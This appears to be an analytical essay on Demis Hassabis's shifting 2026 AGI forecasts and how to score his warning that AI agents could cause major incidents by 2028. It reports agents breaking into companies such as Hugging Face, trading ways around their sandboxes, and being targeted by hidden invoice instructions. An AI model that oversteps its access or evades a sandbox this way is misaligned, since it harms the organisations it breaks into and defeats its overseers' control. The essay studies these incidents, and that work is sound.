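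Hugging Face announced its break-in two days after that July interview, so Hassabis was using the phrase before the public knew about any of the agent break-ins he later applied it to. In May and July he mostly talked about the capabilities of AI systems, but by Dublin he was talking about things agents had already done. The break-ins are better evidence for a warning than capabilities alone, because they also show that the companies' precautions had failed.

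The phrase "foothills of the singularity" is weak evidence of how alarmed Hassabis was in October. In May he told Axios that he had deliberately used some terms that were "a little bit provocative", to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. This phrase was the best known of them. He used it at Google's developer conference that month to describe the present, and by the singularity he meant the new era that he thinks AGI will begin. He may well believe what these terms imply, but his dates and reasons are better evidence of his views than his metaphors are.

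### How the AGI date moved

In December 2025 Hassabis told Axios that AGI could still be five to ten years away, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). At Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, reminded him that he had once put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%. He replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

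Later in the same conversation, he mentioned "my timelines of like five to 10 years". Counted from January 2026, that range starts in January 2031, which conflicts with his earlier answer that AGI had an even chance of arriving by the end of the decade. He was probably using the range loosely. He was clearer that AGI was not imminent. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that he considered current systems "nowhere near" it. On stage he said that "one or two missing ingredients" might remain, and that inventing a new theory was much harder for AI than solving an existing problem.

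Panda (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, quoted Hassabis as expecting AGI "maybe in the next five to eight years" at the February summit. Later that week he said "maybe within the next five years", according to Outlook Business' *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation*. Some reports have him saying "5 to 10 years" at the summit, which would clash with what he said in May, but they most likely repeat the figure from Davos.

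The correction removes only part of the conflict. Five to eight years from February 2026 means 2031 to 2034, still later than most of the dates he gave in May. "Within five years" means by February 2031, which fits those dates well. Within a few days, five years went from his earliest date to his latest, and it seems unlikely that he learned anything in between to justify the change. His spoken dates are evidently accurate to within a few years at best.

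By April he thought AGI was very likely within five years and saw computing power as the main bottleneck, according to a report in the Chinese news outlet The Paper, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026). In May he told Axios that AGI could be four years away or less. He still broadly expected it around 2030, but now saw 2029 as possible. He gave a similar date that month in a talk at Stanford University, which McDowell (2026) published with a machine-made transcript. The date appears there as "20, 30 plus or minus a year", which must mean 2030, since he had just said that AGI was a few years away.

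McDowell published the talk on 18 June, which led The Paper to treat it as a new estimate made two months after April's, but Hassabis did not revise his estimate in June. The Paper also presented "three to five years" as a quotation from the talk. Hassabis had given a calendar year, though the conversion was fair. In his July essay he was vaguer, writing that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", a line quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*.

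Hassabis's most recent AGI estimate comes from a profile in the Wall Street Journal's magazine, published about eight days after the Dublin speech. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala reported that Hassabis now expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five earlier in 2026. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," Hassabis said. Two to three years from 22 October 2026, when the first reports appeared, is October 2028 to October 2029. Journalists calculated the "2028 or 2029" in press reports themselves. Hassabis doesn't seem to have given a new date in November or early December.

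Between December 2025 and October 2026, the earliest date in his range for AGI became 26 months earlier, moving from December 2030 to October 2028, and the latest became more than six years earlier, moving from December 2035 to October 2029. He had largely stopped mentioning the possibility that AGI would take a long time. If the 50% estimate from Davos was his real view in January, his estimate moved by only about 20 months, from the end of 2030 to the middle of his new range.

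At Stanford, Hassabis said that several developments had arrived earlier than he expected and that agents had become useful in people's work. He told Axios that the industry seemed to have found the right technical path. In May he saw only "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers more productive. He did not claim that AI was already improving itself without human help.

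However, 24matins reported that Hassabis listed some remaining obstacles in an April conversation with the start-up investor Y Combinator. Models did not keep learning from experience, they lost track of long tasks, and they could solve a difficult mathematical problem and then fail at elementary logic. The reports of the October interview don't specify which of these had become less of a problem.

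"Updating nearer and nearer" is also a slightly odd thing for a forecaster to say. If he expects next year's estimate to be earlier than this year's, he already has a reason to give the earlier date now. A good forecaster's revisions should therefore be unpredictable, and some should move the date later. Several revisions in one direction can reflect real surprises, and 2026 had plenty of them. But if the date keeps moving closer throughout 2027, he will seem to have been changing his mind too slowly.

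### The predictions on one timeline

The table orders his predictions by the last date each could come true. For this ordering, the decade ends with 2030 and "a couple of years" means two.

| Period or deadline | Prediction | When he made it | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | A US standards body starts work | 14 July 2026 | A hope |
| To May 2027 | Agents provide a "practice run" for AGI | May 2026 | "A little bit like" |
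| By 14 January 2028 | Open models have today's hacking abilities and graver biological and nuclear ones | 14 July 2026 | "Could", in a paraphrase |
| By mid-2028 | Biological, nuclear and other risks arrive | Mid-2026 | "Maybe" |
| By 31 December 2028 | AI agents cause major incidents | 14 October 2026 | "Could", unless people do more |
| By February 2028 to February 2029 | Robotics has "breakout moments" | February 2026 | No hedge reported |
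| October 2028 to October 2029 | AGI | October 2026 | "Soon", without a probability |
| By 31 December 2030 | AGI | January 2026 | 50% |
| By February 2031 | AGI | February 2026, later in the summit week | "Maybe" |
| By April 2031 | AGI | April 2026 | Very likely |
| 2029 to 2031 | AGI | May 2026 | "Maybe" |
| February 2031 to February 2034 | AGI | February 2026, earlier in the summit week | "Maybe" |
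| December 2030 to December 2035 | AGI | December 2025 | "Could", in a paraphrase |
| January 2031 to January 2036 | AGI | January 2026 | A passing remark |

Hassabis's predictions are broadly consistent about the order of events. He expects dangerous abilities to spread first, then agents to cause major incidents, and then AGI to arrive. His dates for AGI conflict, mostly because he changed his mind during the year.

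While Hassabis's predicted date for AGI moved closer, his deadline for serious danger moved later, from January 2028 in the July interview to the end of 2028 in Dublin. The simplest explanation is that he was talking about different dangers. But people also say "the next couple of years" to mean "soon", and a deadline like that gets later as time passes. A few statements from one summer and autumn aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If he says in late 2027 that major incidents could come in the next couple of years, without mentioning that he has said so before, his dates will deserve less trust.

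### Misuse and loss of control

Hassabis worried about both misuse and loss of control throughout the year, but he gave loss of control more weight in October. At Davos, Minton Beddoes asked him about models that had proved capable of deception. Hassabis started with bad actors who might repurpose AI, and called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space". He said the danger was that competing projects would leave too little time and space for that work.

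In India he named both risks, said he had always worried about them, and linked loss of control to the approach of AGI. He said more about loss of control in a Bloomberg interview during the summit, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*. He said that more autonomous systems would be more useful but could end up "doing things that maybe we didn't intend".

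He used almost the same argument in Dublin eight months later, according to 刘. The break-ins therefore gave him examples rather than a new theory of what might go wrong, and probably made him think the danger was closer. In February he had linked loss of control to AGI, which he thought might be five or more years away. By October he thought agents might cause major incidents well before AGI arrived.

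The argument also looks stronger now than it did in February. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

Hassabis was still worried about misuse, and his July prediction about open models is mostly about what people might do with them. The difference in emphasis also reflects what interviewers and audiences asked about. As 刘 noted, the debate on AI safety had moved during the year from whether models produce harmful content to whether agents stay within the limits on their access.

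### The slowdown and the fear of bad rules

Hassabis's support for slowing AI development is a policy position rather than a prediction, but it affects how to read his dates. At Davos he said it might be good to move slightly slower than even his own timeline, so that society could get the change right, but that this would require coordination. Amodei, who expected human-level AI sooner, said he preferred Hassabis's timeline but doubted that rival countries could make an enforceable agreement to slow down.

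In May, Hassabis described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would benefit from cooperating but each participant gains by defecting. A laboratory that spends longer making its model safe falls behind one that releases immediately. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported his July proposal for a coordinated slowdown. That proposal and his support for Amodei's call in September both fit this view.

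A month later he moved his AGI date closer. Expecting laboratories to slow down would have given him a reason to move it back, so he was probably not counting on an agreement. If so, he was asking companies in Dublin to do more about security while expecting their race to continue.

He also told the Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". According to The Paper, he thought that legislating before people understood the technology would almost inevitably produce the wrong rules. Kanchwala found this hard to reconcile with the Dublin warning. The reversal is smaller than it seems, because he had said at Stanford that any rule written two years earlier would almost certainly have been wrong by then. He wanted rules that could change quickly, a point he repeated in Dublin.

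Waiting for a better understanding is still a problem, because Hassabis also said at Stanford that progress was running ahead of understanding. If this continues, governments could wait until the end of 2028 and know no more about the newest agents than they do now, while major incidents could happen at any time. An imperfect rule, such as one requiring offline sandboxes, might be better than none.

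### Serious incidents before AGI

Two years from 22 October 2026 is 22 October 2028, ten weeks before the Dublin window ends. Almost all of the window therefore comes before the earliest date Hassabis now gives for AGI.

Hassabis's Dublin warning is largely independent of his AGI forecast. A reader who thinks AGI is decades away can still take the warning seriously, since agents that were far from AGI broke into several companies in 2026. The warning will be no less credible if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2029. A major incident in 2027 would also be poor evidence that AGI was close, because the agents of 2026 could probably have caused one.

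The order also determines how much time people would have to learn from a serious incident. Hassabis's idea of a "practice run" requires time between the practice and the real thing. If the first serious incident happened in November 2027, the middle of the Dublin window, AGI would follow 11 to 23 months later on his October estimate, and at least two years later on his May estimate of around 2030. Eleven months is long enough for laboratories to change how they test agents, but governments rarely write, pass and enforce a new law that quickly.

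A period without serious incidents before AGI would not necessarily be reassuring. Companies could have improved their security, or agents could have happened to choose harmless targets. In the second case, the first serious incident would involve a much more capable system, and people would have had less practice at dealing with such incidents.

### Predictions that can already be checked

Few of the predictions have come due, and most of those that have were too vague to be proved wrong. The clearest test is the US standards body, which Hassabis hoped would be operating by the end of 2026. It was still only a proposal in early December, so it will almost certainly miss the date. He had called this a hope rather than a prediction, and it depended on the US government and rival companies. But the delay suggests that he overestimated how quickly institutions can act. That is a reason to take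 his Dublin warning more seriously, because the warning depends on companies and governments failing to do enough.

Hassabis's prediction of a "practice run" has held up best so far. Within two months of the May interview, hundreds of agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, and companies and governments spent the autumn arguing about what to do. Hassabis had not predicted a break-in, though. Google's own Gemini models broke into three companies in May, and the public record doesn't show whether he knew about this when he gave the interview.

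His February remark about agents doing unintended things also proved correct, but it had no date and covered everything from a wrongly booked train to a hacked company. The claim about energy and water systems is harder to judge. None of the agent break-ins described earlier hit a power or water company, but Hassabis may have meant people using AI as a tool, and those break-ins aren't evidence for or against that.

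At Davos he also expected AI to begin affecting entry-level jobs and internships in 2026. He said he could already feel a slowdown in hiring, so the prediction partly described what he thought was happening. Isomorphic Labs plans to file its first application to test a drug in people by the end of December, according to The Paper. Whether it meets that target will be another test of his predictions, but it will be better evidence about drug development than about his judgement of AI risks.

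None of Hassabis's dates for AGI has arrived yet. When they do, people may disagree about whether AGI has been achieved because, as 24matins pointed out, there is no universal test for it. Hassabis has suggested training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The AI Corner described a version with a 1901 cutoff. A system that passed either test would impress almost everyone, but a company could announce AGI long before anyone had tried these tests.

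## How likely the forecast is, by other forecasts and the evidence

Hassabis gave no probability in Dublin. Other people have published forecasts of large AI-caused harm by specific dates, but almost all of them are about a different event from the one he warned of. Most of the forecasts with numbers were made in late 2025, before the first of the break-ins.

### Warnings from inside the industry

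Five days before the Dublin speech, Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe. They had in mind a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that would cut people off from banking, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months, which means by 9 October 2027.

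This forecast is bolder than Hassabis's. The insiders said "will" where he said "could", they attached no condition, and their deadline falls almost 15 months before his window closes. Their forecast is also broader, because it includes both a criminal misusing a released model and a swarm of agents escaping from a test. If no such incident has happened by the end of October 2027, the insiders will have been wrong, but Hassabis's window will still be open. The two forecasts are easy to confuse because Internetua reported them in the same article.

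Curi did not name the insiders or say how many there were, and none of them offered a probability. Curi also wrote that many top researchers and executives consider a major incident inevitable, but the link for this claim leads to an earlier Axios story about a single warning by Dario Amodei that several security experts disputed. OpenAI told Curi that it did not treat its own scenarios as inevitable.

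In an essay on 12 September, Amodei worried that in six to 12 months a swarm like the one at Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). The damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars, more than a thousand times the $100 million minimum in the middle threshold. A year without such an attack would not prove him wrong, because he was describing an ability that a swarm could have by September 2027 and never use.

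### What security specialists expect

*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that specialists disagreed about Amodei's warning. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought swarms of AI agents could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel found the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that its proponents never show how the concept would become reality.

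Madduluri and Dhamani could both be right. An attack on one supplier could cost billions without giving anyone control of the internet, and it would easily count as a serious incident. Most of the sceptics' objections concern the scale of Amodei's scenario, so they apply less to Hassabis's more modest warning.

Other security warnings have been urgent but vague. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets. In February, several of the seven former officials and other experts Axios interviewed for *The Big One* (2026) said utilities were vulnerable. These warnings mostly concern misuse, whereas Hassabis warned mainly about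 loss of control.

### Prediction platforms

Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has a more useful question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*. It covers incidents that result directly from an AI's decisions or output and cost at least $1 billion, counting each death as $10 million. In October 2025, traders put the chance of such an incident at 25% by the end of 2026, 45% by the end of 2027 and 54% by the end of 2028.

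If 2026 ends without such an incident, those figures imply a chance of about 39% by the end of 2028, since 29 of the remaining 75 percentage points fall in 2027 and 2028. The loss has to be ten times the middle threshold's minimum, so the event is rarer than the one Hassabis warned about. But the question covers any AI system, so a faulty trading program could count.

A second Manifold question, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, comes closer to the middle threshold. In December 2025 its traders gave about 35% to an AI system causing more than 100 deaths or $100 million of damage within three days, by 2027. The AI has to be primarily at fault, so most misuse would probably not count. Hardly anyone had traded on the question, and the prices implied an average toll of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, which few people would defend.

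Metaculus is a site that pools its users' estimates. In October 2025, on the page for its question *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), forecasters gave a 9% chance to a significant US blackout before 2028 caused by a cyberattack on AI systems. They gave a 40% chance to an AI malfunction before 2032 that kills at least 1,000 people or costs at least $200 billion. The 40% looks too high next to Manifold's 71% for a loss of only $1 billion by 2030, because disasters usually become much rarer as they get larger.

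Metaculus forecasters gave low final probabilities to two earlier questions about AI cyberattacks, and neither event happened. One question, written by dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), was whether an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The other was whether a major cyberattack would use a language model in some important way before the same deadline. The final estimates were 0.5% and 0.4%, but they are weak evidence of foresight because it is easy to give a low estimate when the deadline is near.

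Loose rules are another weakness of these platforms. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares such questions. One reader asked whether the roughly $1 trillion effect on technology companies when the Chinese model DeepSeek became popular would count as a disaster. Two of the questions did not explicitly exclude it.

| Forecast | Date made | Event | Deadline | Chance | Main difference from Hassabis's event |
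|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders, in Curi | October 2026 | Major AI event | October 2027 | "Will", no number | Includes misuse and has no condition |
| Amodei, in Franzen | September 2026 | Swarm able to take over the internet | September 2027 | "Could", no number | An ability, without any harm required |
| Manifold, $1 billion question | October 2025 | $1 billion of losses, or 100 deaths | End of 2028 | 54% | Any AI system, and a higher threshold |
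| Manifold, three-day question | December 2025 | More than $100 million of damage, or 100 deaths | 2027 | About 35% | Any AI system, within three days |
| Metaculus, blackout | October 2025 | US blackout from an attack on AI systems | Before 2028 | 9% | AI is the target, and only one country counts |
| Metaculus, malfunction | October 2025 | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 40% | Much larger, with three more years |

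In July 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch considered an even more extreme event, in which governments shut down much of the global internet before 2028 in response to an AI-caused catastrophe. It judged that AI's attack abilities were still far below what a global collapse would require. That judgment is compatible with a smaller incident, such as a week of disruption at one hospital or port.

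### Why incidents could get worse

Hassabis's reason was that the systems will become more powerful. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks its models can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. If that rate continued from the Dublin speech to the end of 2028, agents could handle tasks about a hundred times as long. An agent that can work longer can get further into a well-defended network, though harm might not grow as fast.

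There are also more agents, and people keep discovering things they have done. Franzen described a little-used German programmers' wiki where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left roughly 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. The agents used the posts to trade answers and ways around their sandboxes. Researchers then found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used in the same way. In May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agents also targeted RubyGems, a library of software packages, and researchers linked them to hundreds of malicious packages.

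Wider access probably matters most. The break-ins of 2026 did limited harm largely because of the agents' goals and the systems they happened to reach, and every new connection to a hospital or a factory adds another system that agents could reach. Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) described employees who build their own agents, often at home, and connect them to their employers' systems without realising it. These agents need no hacking skill because they already have the employees' access. In a poll cited in the article, 48% of cybersecurity professionals named agents as the leading route of attack for 2026.

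Misuse could also get worse if ordinary criminals gain the skills of the best hackers. The *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* drew on a small 2025 survey of security experts and forecasters about worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high if AI had made elite hacking skills widely available. Sabin reported that by September 2026 researchers at the security company Calif had used AI models to help build a worm that targeted WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. It could take over accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

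### Why they might not

Ordinary precautions would have stopped many of the attacks so far. Claude and Gemini got into companies through weak, guessed or exposed passwords, and good password practice works against more capable agents too. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, Andrew Jones of Adaptive Security recommended limiting what an organisation's own agents can access and logging what they do.

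But organisations are slow to do it. In the first half of 2026, attackers started using 88% of newly published demonstrations of software weaknesses within 48 hours, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike reported by SiliconANGLE. A hospital that installs updates once a month is exposed for most of that month. Familiar tactics can therefore still cause a serious incident if agents use them faster than defenders can respond.

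Defenders have AI too. In February Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool for finding weaknesses in software, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell sharply, as Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) noted. Investors apparently thought AI would do some of those companies' work. A developer who scans a program before releasing it can remove weaknesses before attackers see them. But scanning helps least with old equipment that nobody updates, and power and water companies have plenty of that.

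Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made a different argument to Sabin. An ordinary botnet runs almost free on stolen machines, while a swarm of AI agents needs expensive computing power. A company that supplies the model can cut the swarm off, and an attacker who uses an open model has to pay for the computers. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The Hugging Face attack shows a weakness in this argument, because OpenAI was paying for the computers and didn't notice what its agents were doing with them.

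Past warnings have a mixed record. In September 2025 John Watters, a former executive at the security company Mandiant, told Axios that an untraceable attack run entirely by an autonomous agent was only months away. Ten months later, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face without human direction. Investigators traced the attack, but Watters was otherwise close. In Axios' *AI is about to supercharge cyberattacks* (2025), Phil Venables, formerly head of security at Google Cloud, said in October 2025 that the only question was whether the wait would be three, six or 12 months. Attackers were widely using agents within that time.

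Both men were roughly right about the kind of attack, but it did not cause a disaster. Hassabis's forecast is about the amount of harm, which is harder to predict because it depends on the victim as well as the attacker.

### What a year without a serious incident would show

As an illustration, if serious incidents happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of a year without one is e^(−*r*), and the chance of at least one in the following two years is 1 − e^(−2*r*).

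| Average rate per year | Chance of a clean year | Chance of an incident in the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 39% |
| 1 | 37% | 86% |
| 3 | 5% | 99.8% |

Even if serious incidents happened at an average rate of three a year, one year in 20 would have none by chance. At the usual 95% confidence level, a year without one therefore rules out only rates above about three, and the remaining rates are consistent with almost any chance of an incident over the next two years. Few people expect three serious incidents a year, but the incident-free year also does little to distinguish between more realistic rates. Such a year is only somewhat less likely at a rate of 0.25 a year than at 0.05, although the higher rate makes an incident over the next two years about four times as likely.

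The rate is probably not constant, because agents are becoming more capable and numerous, and defences are changing too. A past average can't show whether the rate is rising or falling. If the rate was 0.25 during the clean year and then doubled each year, the chance over the next two years would be 78% instead of 39%. If it halved each year, the chance would be 17%.

The incidents are also not independent, because one mistake can produce several at once, as the errors in Irregular's exercises did. Some incidents may also go unrecognized, so a year can appear to have had none when it did. A company could lose $100 million to an intruder and never learn that the intruder was an AI agent.

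### Misuse is the likelier route

The odds depend heavily on whether misuse counts. Human attackers already cause losses above $100 million, as they did at Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover in 2025. If misuse counts, criminals only need to use agents to carry out an attack of that size. They are already moving in this direction. Curi described a hacker who allegedly used AI tools built on Chinese models to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. A serious incident through misuse seems more likely than not by the end of 2028.

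Loss of control, the main subject of Hassabis's warning, has no comparable history of large losses. For such a loss to occur, an agent would have to go wrong somewhere that matters, with nobody able to stop it in time. A chance of perhaps 15% to 40% that this happens by the end of 2028 seems reasonable. The upper end is close to the Manifold figures, while the lower end allows for better sandboxes and the fact that several known break-ins came from the same faulty exercises. This range is a judgement, and a single well-documented near miss at a hospital would be a good reason to raise it.

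### What a laboratory founder knows and wants

Hassabis has information that outside forecasters lack. He advises on unreleased Google models and talks to the heads of other AI labs. People in his position can also learn of incidents, such as Gemini's break-ins, months before the public does.

However, his inside knowledge is mostly about what agents can do. The harm from a break-in also depends on whether a hospital keeps good backups or a bank can isolate an infected network, and security officials know more about that. Chris Krebs, who ran the US government's cybersecurity agency during Donald Trump's first term, told Axios that organisations should be able to spot an AI inside their networks and shut it down fast. If most of them can't, Hassabis may be too optimistic in expecting the danger to come from future models.

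His agreement with Amodei and the unnamed insiders is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their forecasts are not independent. The forecasters all work in the same small industry and had all seen the same attack on Hugging Face.

A warning about powerful agents advertises their power, and it supports Hassabis's proposal for a standards body, which critics of such plans might call regulatory capture. Curi reported that AI companies saw no chance of new regulation passing soon but wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, argued that people should take Anthropic's September warning seriously, but not as cover for entrenching American laboratories; the same caution applies to Google.

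But a company that sells agents also has reasons to play down their dangers. While the Hugging Face attack was still news, Sam Altman was in Washington pushing for the quick release of OpenAI's latest model. Public warnings can also be used against a company in court. If a Gemini agent shut down a port in 2028, the port's lawyers could quote the Dublin speech to show that Google's own AI chair had foreseen something like it. California is already arguing that OpenAI should have foreseen the Hugging Face attack. Hassabis's interests are therefore a better reason to doubt his proposed remedy than to doubt that he believes the warning.

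## How to score the forecast, and the record since October 2026

The Dublin warning needs five resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for which events would make a forecast true or false. Without them, someone looking back in 2028 could make Hassabis seem right or wrong by choosing the rules then.

| Point | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent itself carried out at least one step without which the harm would not have happened. A government body, a court, the agent's developer or an independent investigator has published evidence of this. |
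| Severity | A single incident led to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a loss of at least $100 million. |
| Cause | Nobody asked for the harm. Attacks by people using agents go into a separate misuse score. |
| Window | The harm happened between 14 October 2026 and 31 December 2028, even if the public learned of it later. |
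| Condition | Security counts as strengthened if at least three of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta test new models in offline sandboxes that an outsider has checked. They must have started before the incident or, if there is none, by 31 December 2027. |

### The reasons for the rules

Hackers now use AI for so many things that a loose definition of the event would include almost any large hack. A hacker who uses a chatbot to polish a phishing email and then breaks in by hand has not used an agent. Published evidence matters because people often guess at AI's role in the days after a breach. Requiring it means some real cases will go uncounted because nobody can prove that an agent was involved.

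The severity rule applies to each incident separately. If a hundred gangs use the same tool to steal $1 million each, the thefts are separate incidents and none meets the threshold. The threshold is met if one group of agents working together takes $1 million from each of a hundred companies, because that counts as a single incident. Money that the victims recover does not count as a loss. Deaths count only if they result from unauthorised access or control or, in the misuse score, from an attack.

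Dating incidents by when the harm occurred excludes the early 2026 break-ins that companies are still disclosing. It also means the score cannot be final on 1 January 2029, because some incidents may not have been disclosed by then. The slowest disclosure among the 2026 break-ins took about eight months, so it is sensible to give a provisional score in January 2029 and a final one on 30 September.

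The forecast's condition was the hardest rule to make workable. Companies had already done "more" by December 2026, and AFP's wording, "appropriate", is circular. Using offline sandboxes as the test avoids both problems. They were Hassabis's most specific request, and an outsider can check whether a test environment has an internet connection.

By this rule, security had not been strengthened by early December. Anthropic had suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, but no similar step by the other three companies was publicly known. The threshold of three companies out of four is arbitrary, and good sandboxes would not stop an agent from going wrong later in a customer's network. A reader who prefers a different test can write it down now.

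A scorer could start by checking the incidents in Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a live timeline with charts of the companies, agents and techniques involved. It covers reported incidents of any size, so most will fail the severity rule. It will also lack incidents that companies have kept quiet about.

### Whether misuse counts

The score depends most on whether the scorer counts attacks by people using agents, or only harm that nobody asked an agent to cause.

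There is a reasonable case for counting incidents in which criminals use AI agents as well as those in which agents cause harm on their own. Reuters took Hassabis to be talking about hacking incidents, and criminals cause most of those. He also wanted people to "secure" the systems, which could include keeping them out of criminals' hands. The distinction would also matter little to patients whose hospital had lost its records.

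The case for scoring misuse and loss of control separately is stronger than the case for combining them. In most of the agent break-ins before the speech, nobody had asked the agent to break in, so a major incident of the same kind would be a loss of control. Misuse is also more likely to cause a $100 million loss, so counting it would give Hassabis credit for a much easier forecast.

The two can be hard to tell apart, because agents now do so much of a criminal's work. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, described hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters". One popular tool, ARTEX, is open-source software for testing a network's defences. According to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, a user describes a goal in words and AI agents turn it into commands with little further help. But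 ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) pointed out that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. If a criminal tells an agent to rob a bank and it does, that is misuse, even if the agent chose every step.

A scorer can settle most borderline cases by comparing the harm with what the agent was told to do. Suppose the criminal's agent also shuts down a hospital because the hospital and the bank share a computer supplier. The criminal asked only for the theft, so the shutdown belongs in the loss-of-control score. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes the risk of an invoice with hidden instructions that trick a company's own agent into paying, which would count as misuse.

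The security condition also works badly for misuse. ARTEX came out in July 2026 and disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup relayed a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, but better sandboxes at OpenAI or Google would not have removed any of the panels.

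Whether misuse counts as a serious incident can change the score a lot. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a reader gives a 60% chance of a serious incident, and the only one by the end of 2028 is a theft by criminals using agents. If misuse counts, the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't, the score is 0.6² = 0.36. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the forecast beats that baseline only if misuse counts. Readers can avoid this ambiguity by writing down two probabilities, one for incidents caused by misuse and one for other incidents.

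### The four possible outcomes

How much a reader could learn about Hassabis's warning depends on both whether security improves and whether a serious incident happens. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that if he is right about the danger, the chance of a serious incident in the window is 40% without real reforms and 10% with them. If he is wrong, it is 5% either way.

The last column of the table shows how confident a reader who started at 50% should be in Hassabis's warning after seeing the outcome. It is the chance of the outcome if Hassabis is right, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of the same outcome if he is wrong.

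| Security strengthened? | Serious incident? | What it would show | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The warning came true as he gave it. | 89% |
| No | No | The danger was probably smaller than he suggested, though "could" allows for luck. | 39% |
| Yes | Yes | The forecast did not apply, but agents were dangerous and the reforms were not enough. | 67% |
| Yes | No | Almost nothing about whether he was right. | 49% |

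If real reforms were followed by two years without a serious incident, that would neither confirm nor refute Hassabis's warning. He could argue that the reforms had worked, and a sceptic could answer that there had never been much to prevent. On these figures, the chance of two such years is 90% if he is right and 95% if he is wrong, too small a difference to show which is true. The warning may help to bring about this result, since he gave it to persuade people to act.

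Other evidence might settle the argument. If sandbox records showed agents repeatedly trying and failing to reach outside systems, the reforms would deserve some of the credit. Comparing companies that had reformed with companies that hadn't would also help. If neither group had any near misses, the sceptic would have the better case.

### The Binance theft

By early December 2026, no publicly known incident had met all four rules, which cover event, severity, cause and window. The largest loss came on 29 October, 15 days after the speech, when hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion of it. Even if Binance recovers all the frozen money, the loss would still be about 35 times the threshold.

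It is much less clear that an agent helped cause it. The FBI blamed North Korean state hackers, and North Korea denied involvement. Binance traced the campaign to June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install an AI coding tool. In September the hackers got into another engineer's computer through a fake job interview, and from there reached the tools that control the exchange's wallets. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' techniques. This means they tampered with Binance's AI tools, but an AI agent didn't necessarily do any of the hacking.

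*North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said the thieves who robbed the company had used AI to analyse parts of its source code, cutting months of work to a day, according to Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026). The same article quoted the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, as finding "no public evidence" of AI tools in the break-in.

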